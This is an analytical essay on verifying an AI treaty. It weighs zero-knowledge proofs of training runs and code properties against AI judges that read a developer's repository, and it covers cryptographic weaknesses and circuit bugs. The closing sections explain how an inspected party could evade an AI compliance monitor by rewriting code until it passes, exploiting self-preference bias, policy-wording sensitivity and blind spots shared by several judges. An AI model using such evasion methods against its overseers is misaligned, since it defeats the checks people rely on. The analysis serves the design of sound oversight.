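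Sun (2026) reported in *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* that an earlier version of OpenVM proved 19.4 million cycles per second on one GPU and 964 million on 64. At the single-GPU rate, the 1.3 million steps of the OpenSSL proof would take less than a tenth of a second. This comparison somewhat overstates OpenVM's advantage because the steps in the OpenSSL proof included checks for leaked data. The benchmark also used Ethereum blocks, which are public, so it does not test how well OpenVM keeps secrets.

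These speeds make it feasible to prove an analysis of a whole repository. Suppose an analysis tool needs an hour on one 3-gigahertz processor core, or roughly 10¹³ cycles, to go through the developer's code. Proving that run would take 64 GPUs about three hours. Proving a real tool's run might take several times longer, because a desktop processor does more per cycle than the simple one inside a zkVM, but it would still take little computation compared with a large training run.

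### "This code never does X"

A faster prover does not improve the analysis itself. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do (Rice's theorem, 1953). An analysis that always finishes must therefore misjudge some programs or leave some undecided.

Designers can choose which kind of mistake an analysis makes. Cuéllar and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a secret bit and returns the bit if it is true or its opposite if it is false. The result is always "true", so it reveals nothing about the bit, but many taint analyses would mark it as sensitive because the function computed it from a secret. Such an analysis over-approximates, meaning it flags every real leak along with some harmless code.

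When checking a claim that code never does something, it is safe to over-approximate what the code can do. For example, the safety team's test suite would violate clause B if somebody connected its scorer to the training program. The parties could agree on the narrower condition that the scorer's output never reaches the training program. If a sound taint analysis finds no path between them, the code it examined contains none, and the developer can prove in zero knowledge that the analysis found none.

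If the analysis reports a path, the developer may still be innocent. For example, both programs might write to the same results folder, which the tool treats as one object. The developer would then have to rewrite the code until the tool stops reporting a path. Such false alarms are more likely in Python, the usual language of AI research, because a Python program can choose which module to load while it is running, and a conservative analysis has to allow for any of them.

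An accuser needs the opposite kind of analysis, since a proof that OpenSSL *may* leak passwords would not persuade anyone to fix it. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore designed rules that report a leak only where one certainly occurs, even though such rules miss other leaks. A developer can't use this analysis to show compliance, because it can pass a program that contains violations.

Rice's theorem rules out an automatic answer for every program, but someone may still find a proof for a particular one. The prover can then show that the proof is valid while keeping both the proof and the program secret. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) uses this approach to check a hidden proof that two regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, match exactly the same strings. Writing such proofs for ordinary software takes experts a long time,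 which is one reason to let AI models write them.

### A proposal for training runs

Clause A is about a computation far larger than any code analysis. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for an overhead below 10% by proving only random samples of the training run.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret specification of the model and the training procedure.
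2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. A device that the inspecting party controls hashes the traffic between servers, so that the developer cannot make up a run that never took place.
3. The inspecting party signs the published record, after which nobody can change it. Only then does it reveal which training step and which positions in the intermediate results it wants to check.
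4. The developer reruns that step from saved weights and uses a zkVM to prove that the numbers at those positions follow from the committed inputs.

The commitments are Merkle trees. The developer hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. She can later show that a number belongs to a tree of a billion entries with a chain of 30 hashes, so the proof doesn't have to process the rest of the data.

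If a cheater changes a fraction f of the entries in an intermediate result, k random samples all miss the change with probability (1 − f)^k. With 4,605 samples, a change to 1% of the entries goes undetected with probability 10⁻²⁰. A change to 0.1% goes undetected about 1% of the time, and a change to 0.01% more often than not.

To enforce a limit on computation, each proof includes a running total F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, where F_step is the number of operations in one training step, and fails if the total exceeds the declared maximum. A developer might try to evade this limit by training on more data than she committed to. If she uses α times as much, a random check lands on committed data with probability 1/α, so Q checks all miss the extra data with probability α^(−Q). If she doubles the data, seven checks detect it with 99% probability. Extra training steps would show up in the traffic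 between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a computation limit alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

The same proofs could show how a model was trained, for example that the run included no reinforcement learning. They could also show that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the training data, although a developer who knows the classifier can look for harmful data that it does not flag.

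For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost $100 million by the proposal's estimate, proving one complete training step would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. A mix of ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller checks would cost about $326,000. Slower training would cost more, at $2 million to $10 million, because the developer has to make the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. GPUs normally use whatever order is fastest, and since they round after each addition, two runs of the same step can differ slightly, but the proof needs results that match to the last bit.

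Most of this exists only as a design. The group measured the slowdown from fixed ordering on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs. The slowdown rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the text sequences grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The budget for a model almost 60 times larger is an extrapolation. The group also found that a common operation, adding up results across the GPUs in a server, loses 64% of its bandwidth in the best fixed-order setting. The zkVM circuits for GPU arithmetic, the network device and the method for matching network traffic to the model's numbers do not exist yet. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The group calls this the riskiest of its thirteen open problems and expects a deployable proof of concept in about three years.

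The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. Frontier developers increasingly rely on all three, so the scheme would not work for many of the runs that would be most important to check under a treaty signed today.

Sampling works well for checking training because a cheat worth attempting usually changes a large share of the numbers. It doesn't help with clause B, because a single file can violate that clause. If one file in a repository of 50,000 is forbidden, a random sample of 4,605 files will include it only about 9% of the time.

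### Reading ten million tokens

An AI judge for clause B therefore has to read everything. Models read text as tokens, word fragments of about four characters, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Epoch AI gives context windows of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude models and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists 1.05 million, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

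Suppose the developer's repository contains ten million tokens, or about 40 megabytes of code. If the judge reads 900,000 tokens at a time, leaving some room for the question and its notes, it needs twelve passes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading the repository once costs $80. Writing 10,000 tokens of notes in each pass, at $40 per million, adds about $5. OpenAI charges more for long prompts, so reading in smaller pieces is cheaper with its models.

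| Model | Tokens per pass | Passes | Price per million input tokens | Cost of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 900,000 | 12 | $8 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 900,000 | 12 | $20 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 250,000 | 40 | $10 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small model) | 250,000 | 40 | $0.10 | $1 |

Reading is also fast. Epoch AI's measurements imply that Claude Opus 5 needs about 20 seconds to read a twelfth of the repository, or four minutes for all of it, if it answers without reasoning first. All these figures are for the companies' own servers. Two parties running a model in a sealed environment would pay for the hardware instead, and they would need a model whose weights they are allowed to load there.

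A single reading can miss violations that span several files. If the scorer is in the second pass and the line that connects it to the training program is in the ninth, the model never sees them together. The parties could cut the repository into 23 pieces of up to 450,000 tokens and have the model read every pair, which takes 253 passes and costs about $1,800 with Claude Fable 5.2. Showing the model every combination of three files would take 5,984 passes over 34 smaller pieces and cost about $43,000, before any discount for repeated text.

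In practice, an AI agent explores a codebase much as a programmer would. It lists the folders, searches for promising words, opens the files it finds and follows references from one file to another. It can also divide the work among subagents, each with its own context window. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand of them. As its context window fills up, an agent replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does this by default before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

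This lets an agent find the scorer and the configuration line without reading every pair of files, but it can go wrong. A search for "research" misses a scorer with a generic name. A subagent may correctly report that its folder holds an ordinary test suite but leave out the detail that matters to another subagent. Summaries also lose information. CometAPI's *What is GPT-6 Astra* describes a summary that omits why an attempted fix failed, and notes that newer versions of Codex can consult after the context window fills.

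To reduce the risk, the parties can use a simple program, rather than the agent, to feed every file to the model in a fixed order and check off each one. An agent can then investigate whatever looked suspicious. The parties would know that the model had received the whole repository, but not that it had understood all of it.

The costs look very different for training logs. A run of 100,000 steps on 16,384 GPUs, with one log entry per GPU per step, would produce 1.6 billion entries. If hashing an entry, checking its range and adding it to the total takes around 150 constraints, the proof for clause A needs about 70 GPU-hours, or roughly $140 at the $2 per hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. An AI judge that reads 20 tokens per entry at $8 per million tokens would cost about $260,000 and might still get the sum wrong.

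### Small, legible and authentic data

Zero-knowledge proofs work best when the secret data is small, an algorithm can interpret it, and both sides already know that it is authentic. A cryptocurrency exchange nearly meets these conditions when it wants to show that it can pay its customers. It can put all balances in a Merkle tree and prove that its holdings cover the total, while each customer checks that the tree includes her own balance. The data is one number per customer, and the only operation is addition.

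Claims about AI training are harder to prove. For example, a cloud provider might want to prove that it never trained a model on its customers' files. One can object that the witness would be far too large and nobody could construct the circuit.

A company that spends $100 million on a training run could afford to hash the training set inside a proof, despite its size. A set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, and by the estimates above, hashing it would cost about $4 million with SHA-256 and perhaps $40,000 with Poseidon. The volume would be a bigger problem for an AI judge, since reading 15 trillion tokens costs $120 million with Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.5 million with GPT-6 Luna.

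The objection about the circuit is much stronger. A program can search the training set for exact copies of a customer's files, but the provider could have trained on paraphrases, or on text generated by another model that had been given the files. Recognizing those requires a reader that understands the text. Meaning is also a bigger obstacle than size for the developer's repository. At 40 megabytes, the repository is a modest witness by current standards, but clause B still has no definition to put in the circuit.

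Authenticity remains a problem for both methods. A capable reader may notice inconsistencies, such as a script that calls a module missing from the repository, but a careful developer would remove the script along with the module.

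## What a cryptographic proof guarantees and what it rests on

The inspecting party can check a proof for clause A in milliseconds without seeing any log entries. It believes the result because it can calculate a cheater's best possible chance of passing the check. A game with two pens shows how that calculation works.

### Two pens

Bob is color-blind, and Alice wants to convince him that two pens have different colors, although they look identical to him. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he swaps the pens. Then he shows them again, and Alice has to say whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, she is always right. Bob doesn't learn which pen has which color, because Alice only tells him whether he swapped them, which he already knows.

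If the pens have the same color, Alice sees the same thing whether or not Bob swapped them, so her answer can't depend on the coin. Whatever strategy or computing power she uses, she will be right with probability 1/2. Each toss is independent of the earlier rounds, so her chance of getting through k rounds is 2^−k, which is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a trillion after forty.

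The calculation uses a single fact, that the coin is independent of everything Alice sees, so it covers every strategy she could use, including those nobody has thought of. Testing a lock, by contrast, shows only that it resists the methods the testers tried.

But the calculation holds only if Alice has nothing to go on when she guesses whether Bob swapped the pens. A scratch on one pen, or a movement of Bob's shoulder when he swaps them, would give her a clue. If that lets her guess right 90% of the time, she gets through forty rounds with probability 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The bound is proved only for the game as described, and real proof systems can differ from their descriptions in several places.

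### Proofs and arguments

Unlimited computing power would not help Alice cheat in the pen game, so the game is a proof in the strict sense. Most practical systems, including zkSNARKs, are only arguments, in which a prover with enough computing power could convince the verifier of a false claim.

In the 3-coloring protocol, if the prover commits to the colors with hashes, a cheater could find two different inputs with the same hash, wait for the verifier to pick a line, and then open whichever color passes. Finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts for a good 256-bit hash function. Nobody can make that many attempts, but such pairs exist, so the soundness bound needs an extra term for the chance that the cheater finds one.

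No commitment can protect both sides against unlimited computing power. If it hides the data perfectly, every possible value could have produced it, so a cheater with unlimited computing power can work out how to open it as any of them. A perfectly binding commitment fits only one value, which an observer with the same power can find by trying them all.

Treaty drafters have good reason to favor perfect hiding. Soundness only has to hold while the prover is making the proof. If somebody discovers an attack in 2035, a proof that the inspecting party received in 2026 is still good evidence, unless the developer already knew the attack in 2026. Secrecy, however, has to last as long as the secrets are valuable. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) examines an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to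 decrypt later. They could collect proofs too. Many systems that rely on discrete logarithms hide the witness perfectly, so an attack on their mathematics would allow forgeries but wouldn't expose old secrets.

### Discrete logarithms, pairings and hash functions

Raising 5 to the sixth power and taking the remainder after division by 23 gives 8. Recovering the exponent 6 from 8 is called finding a discrete logarithm. With 23, one can try every exponent, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, the forward calculation stays easy while the backward one becomes infeasible. Modern systems mostly use elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point G by a secret number x is easy, but the best published general method for recovering x on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps.

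*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. Nobody has proved that it can't be solved faster than with the known methods.

Some curves also allow a pairing, an operation that multiplies two hidden numbers and lets the verifier compare the result with other products. This makes very short proofs possible. In Groth16, a widely used pairing-based system, a proof consists of three points that hide numbers A, B and C. The verifier checks, without seeing the numbers, that

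A·B = α·β + X·γ + C·δ.

X comes from the public input. The constants α, β, γ and δ belong to the public parameters, again hidden inside points. An honest prover uses her witness to find A, B and C. A cheater who knew the ratio γ/δ could copy α and β from the parameters for A and B, set C = −X·γ/δ, and satisfy the equation for any public input without a witness. Computing a single discrete logarithm could give her the ratio and let her forge unlimited proofs.

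This failure has already occurred without any new mathematics. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* describes how FoomCash, a cryptocurrency application, launched with γ and δ set to the same value. Their ratio was 1, so anyone could have set C = −X.

The soundness of hash-based systems depends on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, and on hash outputs being unpredictable. These systems don't use discrete logarithms.

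| Family | Examples | Main mathematical assumption | Typical proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | Groth16, most versions of PlonK | Discrete logarithms are hard on curves with a pairing | Hundreds of bytes |
| Discrete-log without pairings | Bulletproofs, some versions of Halo2 | Discrete logarithms are hard on ordinary curves | Kilobytes |
| Hash-based | STARKs, the core of many zkVMs | The hash function resists collisions and behaves like a random function | Tens of kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes |

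A soundness figure depends on the assumption behind it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives an error of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a language-model prover from the second family, but only against cheaters who can't compute discrete logarithms. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives an error of 2^−103 for a hash-based prover, which would still hold after an attack on elliptic curves.

### The December 2026 statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption and signing methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned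 to move to those standards in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

Outsiders have been trying to work out which algorithms are involved. In its December 2 advisory, the NSA told operators of sensitive US systems to look for certain algorithms, including most elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits and pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure because the NSA's earlier guidance already required 384-bit curves or long RSA keys, so he would expect the same list even without a new attack. Pairings would also be on it because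 the NSA had never approved them.

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports an unconfirmed rumor that a new algorithm cuts the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from about 2^128 steps to 2^85. He puts the cost of an attack at roughly $100 million, with estimates ranging from $10 million to $1 billion. That cost would protect most people's bank accounts, but a state that spends as much on a training run could afford the attack and then forge Groth16 proofs indefinitely. Cook also mentions speculation that the NSA has known the attack for a decade. If so, proofs from those years would provide little assurance against a state with comparable cryptographers.

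The clearest warning for proof systems came a day after the joint statement. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation had told users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their money because today's computers can attack a cryptographic system that the application uses. Tornado Cash hides the link between deposits and withdrawals. To withdraw, a user proves in zero knowledge that she made one of the deposits, using a Groth16 proof on a 254-bit pairing-friendly curve.

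The foundation considers ordinary Ethereum wallets safe, although they also use a 256-bit curve. The weakness may therefore be specific to curves with pairings. Or the same attack may work on both kinds of curve but pay off only against Tornado Cash, since breaking a wallet yields one person's money, while forging withdrawal proofs could empty the whole pool.

The weakness exposes the first family in the table if it affects pairings, and the second as well if it affects 256-bit curves in general. Hash-based systems would be exposed only if it affected hash functions, and nothing the companies or the NSA have published suggests that it does. The assurance about NIST's standards doesn't by itself show that proof systems are safe, because those standards cover encryption and signatures but not proof systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased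 models had found a theoretical attack on these post-quantum standards earlier that week, though independent cryptographers judged it impractical.

Two parties choosing a proof system now should probably choose a hash-based one and accept the longer proofs. They should also check how it produces its final proof and which hash function it uses. Several zkVMs wrap a hash-based proof in a pairing-based one to make it short enough for a blockchain, so its security then depends on the pairing as well. Proofs take much less computation with Poseidon than with SHA-256, but cryptographers have had less time to attack Poseidon.

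An AI judge in a TEE has the same problem, because Intel's processors sign their attestation reports with keys on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Anyone who recovered such a key could sign a report that the approved model had run when it hadn't.

### Replacing the verifier's coin with a hash

When Bob tosses the coin, Alice's first wrong answer exposes her cheating. The Fiat–Shamir technique derives the coin toss from a hash of her own messages, so she can make failed attempts without Bob seeing them. If the hash produces a challenge she can't answer, she changes her first message slightly and computes a new hash. Against a twenty-round protocol, she needs about a million attempts, which takes a laptop around a second.

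Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much smaller soundness error. If that error is 2^−k, a cheater who makes T attempts succeeds with probability at most about T × 2^−k. With k = 128, a machine that made 10^18 attempts per second for a century would have at most about a one in a hundred billion chance of success.

Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually model the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. A real hash function is a short program that a cheater can study and build into other programs. Cryptographers had long known of protocols for which no real hash function is safe, but they had designed those protocols to be insecure.

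*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that developers use to check layered circuits. For any choice of hash function, an attacker can construct a circuit and a valid-looking proof of a false statement about it. Roughly, the circuit computes the hash function itself, so it can work out the verifier's supposedly random challenge and prepare for it. The paper also shows that for any circuit C and any desired output, an attacker can build a second circuit and an accepted proof that it produced that output. The second circuit gives the same results as C on every input, so testing it would not reveal anything wrong.

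The attack requires the cheater to influence how the circuit is built, and its most practical form also requires her to know the hash function beforehand. To guard against it, the two sides can write the verification program together and settle the details of the hash function afterwards. This defense is incomplete because other versions of the attack don't depend on the hash function, although they are less practical or need further assumptions. The parties also can't ban hashing from the program, since the circuit for clause A has to hash the training logs.

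In a treaty with only two parties, the inspecting party can send its own random challenges, a simpler option that a blockchain lacks. This removes the need for Fiat–Shamir, and with it the prover's opportunity to practice in private. But outsiders would have to trust that the inspecting party really chose its challenges at random.

Programmers can also implement the technique wrongly. The hash has to cover the public statement as well as the prover's messages. If it leaves out part of the statement, a cheater can compute the challenge first and then choose a statement that fits. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* reports insecure implementations that let attackers forge proofs of random statements. A forged proof of a random statement would help the developer little under clause A, because the treaty fixes the limit and the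 developer has already published the commitment.

### Bugs in circuits and code

*What Don't We Know?*, a 2024 survey by Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs. Of these, 99 were in the circuits, and missing constraints caused about 96% of the circuit bugs. The survey used public audits and disclosures, so it shows what kinds of mistakes people make but not how many circuits contain one.

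Suppose a circuit must compute the remainder when 17 is divided by 5. Division is awkward in a circuit, so the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 17 = 5q + r. An honest prover supplies q = 3 and r = 2. If the programmer forgets to require that r is less than 5, a cheater can supply q = 2 and r = 7. The circuit passes every test with an honest prover, so ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs.

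A small coding mistake can let a prover cheat. zkSecurity, a firm that audits proof systems, describes a 2019 bug in circomlib, a library of ready-made circuits. A programmer had typed a plain equals sign where the language required a different symbol. The line computed the right value but didn't force the prover to use it, so an attacker could have drained Tornado Cash.

Zero knowledge also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has exploited a bug. zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether attackers ever used a flaw in Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, that would have let them counterfeit coins. In April 2025, a researcher showed that a proof program on the Solana blockchain would accept arbitrary forged proofs. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* reports no known exploit. In a compliance check, a forged proof would look just like an honest one.

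AI models have become useful for finding these bugs. In July 2026, Chaliasos and Pham described a critical flaw that their AI auditor had found in OpenVM, the zkVM with the fast Ethereum proofs (*AI meets Cryptography 2*). A library for checking pairings accepted a value from the prover without testing it properly, so a cheater could forge any pairing equality. The proving system itself was sound, and only programs that used the library were at risk. Chaliasos and Pham had scanned the code with one generation of models and repeated the scan as soon as newer ones came out. The parties to a treaty could also rescan code with each new generation of models, but a developer could do the same to find a bug and keep it secret.

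Repairing a flaw in the proof system needs both sides' consent. When ZKsync, another blockchain project, fixed a flaw in its handling of pairings, it had to change the key that verifiers use to check proofs, according to its *Incident Report*. Under a treaty, the inspecting party would have to check that the new key didn't introduce another flaw.

Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a protocol or program, has made some of these layers more reliable since the survey. Solberg proves that every component of Sable's circuit has exactly one valid output for each input, which rules out the remainder bug. Anthropic's prover for language models, FlashProve, has a machine-checked proof of its protocol, but its developers only tested the code and did not formally verify it.

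Soundness doesn't depend on the prover's software. The bound covers every possible prover, including one running faulty or malicious code, so the inspecting party can concentrate on the circuit, the compiler that produced it, and the verifier. The developer still has to worry about the prover's software, because a bug there could put secrets into the proof.

### A true proof of the wrong predicate

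If the parties write down the wrong condition, a violator may be able to meet it. The violator's proof would then be of a true statement, and the soundness bound does not apply because it covers only false ones.

Many AI chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction. Some engineers count this as one operation and others as two. Suppose the negotiators of clause A meant the second convention, but the logging software uses the first. A developer who exceeds the limit by 90% will have logs that total only 95% of it. The developer can then prove compliance without cheating, using genuine logs and a circuit with no missing constraints.

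Formal verification has the same limitation. Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the formulation. A computer can confirm that a circuit matches its specification, but if the specification counts operations in the wrong unit, the circuit will too.

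The parties can look for such errors by running the verification program on invented logs, some of which clearly violate the treaty. They can also have two teams independently write the program from the treaty text and then compare the results. This would reveal the confusion over units if the teams chose different conventions, but not if both chose the wrong one.

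## How far an AI verdict can be trusted when the inspected party wants to pass

An AI judge doesn't need a predicate, so it avoids the problem of proving the wrong one. But its verdicts have no soundness bound, and the parties can learn how often it errs only by testing it. Before the treaty takes effect, engineers from both sides could write 500 repositories that violate clause B and 500 that comply, run the judge on all of them and count its mistakes.

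### Error rates from a test

Suppose the judge passes 25 of the 500 violations and raises an alarm on 10 of the 500 compliant repositories. Its measured false-pass rate is 5% and its measured false-alarm rate is 2%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a paper on the game theory of inspections, labels these two errors β and α.

The AI judge's counterpart to the soundness error is its false-pass rate, β = Pr[judge passes x], where x is a violation drawn at random from a population like the test set. This rate is an average over such violations, whereas the soundness error is the verifier's maximum probability of accepting, taken over all false statements and all of the prover's strategies.

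β is also only an estimate. With 25 misses in 500, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 7%. Even if the judge had caught all 500 violations, the parties could only be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.6%. To show that it was below one in a million, they would need about three million test violations without a single miss. More testing reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't help with a more serious problem.

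### The developer chooses the code

The problem can be put as a short argument:

1. A measured false-pass rate holds for violations like those in the test.
2. A developer who wants to break the rule chooses which violation the judge sees, and can choose one unlike those in the test.
3. The measured rate therefore puts no limit on that developer's chance of passing.

The first premise is ordinary statistics, but the second depends on what the developer can find out. A developer who can run the judge can keep rewriting the forbidden code until a version passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the developer has a better than even chance of finding one within 14 versions, and a 90% chance within 45. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, that version is certain to pass the inspection too, even though the judge's false-pass rate on the test set is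 still 5%.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which studies how a person can check an AI model's claims. They note that good average performance can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit. In their protocol, a model may serve as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim is bounded for every strategy the prover might use. Nobody has such a bound for a language model that reads code.

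The argument doesn't show that the judge is easy to fool, because the forbidden code also has to work and the developer's own engineers have to be able to maintain it. Perhaps no useful version would get past the judge. The developer's real chance could be close to zero or close to one, and we can't tell which from the 5% figure. However, people can write evidence in a way that sways a judge's verdict.

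The two sides could test the judge against people who are trying to fool it. They could hire teams to play the cheating developer, give them the judge and several months, and reward them for every violation that passes. Each violation that passed would reveal a specific weakness that the parties could try to fix. If none passed, the parties would know only that those teams hadn't found a weakness with that much time and money, and they would have to guess how much better a state could do. In two stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model had to defend wrong answers and a second model rejected most of the defenses. This is mildly encouraging, but the first model was only following an instruction and hadn't practiced against the second for months.

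The judge's ability also matters. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another about its answers and accept or reject them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the first model's verdicts were little better than chance, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to assess the answers. A judge that understands AI research less well than the developer's staff could have the same problem.

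### Systematic mistakes

Recent studies have found patterns in AI judges' errors, including the leniency toward a model's own answers that Lu and colleagues observed. Such patterns would worry the parties more than random errors, which a developer could not exploit.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models for yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria, much as an AI judge would give. In one experiment, the models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, then judged whether each program would pass particular tests, 5,685 in all. Their verdicts were checked against the actual test results. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as an unrelated model's. The ratio was about 6 for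 gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and some models showed no such bias.

One reason may be that a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote a program can repeat the misunderstanding when it judges the program. Whatever the cause, GPT-5's high average accuracy hid a weakness that a developer could exploit by using the judge's own model to write code. The parties should at least choose a judge from a different model family than the developer's coding assistants, though this may be hard if the developer uses several.

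Verdicts also depend on how the policy is worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave AI judges a safety policy and records of AI agents at work, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. For the small model DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Across the four small models tested, between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. The larger GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than after a rerun. When the policy became more lenient, GPT-5.6-sol changed 59% of its verdicts, always from unsafe to safe, so it was evidently responding to the policy's meaning.

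*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. After correcting for the disagreement that appeared even when the same instruction was repeated, the study found that rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points when judges said whether a statement was factually correct, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5.

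The parties fix the question in advance, so its wording can't change between inspections. But they need to measure the error rates with that exact wording, and again after every amendment. A negotiator who has tested many equivalent phrasings could also propose the one that lets her own side's code pass.

### Three judges with one blind spot

A natural precaution is to use several AI judges and investigate if any of them flags a violation. Suppose three judges each pass 5% of violations. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three pass a given violation is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

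Now suppose that all three judges overlook the same kind of violation, which makes up 4% of the total. The joint false-pass rate then can't fall below 4%. Each judge also misses another 1% of violations, but if those errors are independent, they raise the joint rate by only about 0.0001 percentage points. The two extra judges therefore reduce the false-pass rate from 5% to about 4%, and a developer who finds the shared blind spot gets past all three every time.

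Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guesses among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

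Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information additional judges provide. Their judges had to pick the better of two responses, and the researchers compared the verdicts with trusted labels. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The main group consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. With ρ = 0.206, these ten judges were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one of them alone.

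If two compliance judges each had a false-pass rate of 5% and their errors were correlated at 0.56, about 2.9% of violations would get past both, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The correlation might be higher or lower for judges that read code, and the parties would have to measure it on their own test cases.

Using more varied judges helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier models' vote, because the small models made more mistakes. A group can also look more independent than it is. When the researchers relabeled some cases so that a few judges with the same bias were wrong together, measured correlation fell even though majority decisions became less reliable. *Decision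 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a cheaper, different kind of judge.

Extra judges also produce extra false alarms. If three judges each raise false alarms on 2% of compliant repositories, independently of one another, then 5.9% of compliant repositories will get a false alarm from at least one judge.

### Choosing the judge after the commitment

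In the pen game, Alice can't prepare for Bob's coin toss. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a conference organizer who wants to check an AI model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet J requirements. If she picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model outputs. She can repeat the check to improve her odds of catching a conflict.

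The treaty parties could similarly agree on a pool of ten judges, wait for the developer to commit to its repository, and then draw one judge at random. A developer whose code fools seven of the ten would have a 30% chance of being caught. Running all ten judges would catch it for certain, but if each judge had an independent false-alarm rate of 2%, this would also stop about 18% of compliant repositories.

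Drawing the judge at random prevents the developer from tailoring its code to one known judge. It does not give the parties a bound like the organizer's, because her checks are exact and a schedule with a conflict must fail at least one of them. A forbidden repository could pass all ten judges, and shared blind spots make that more likely.

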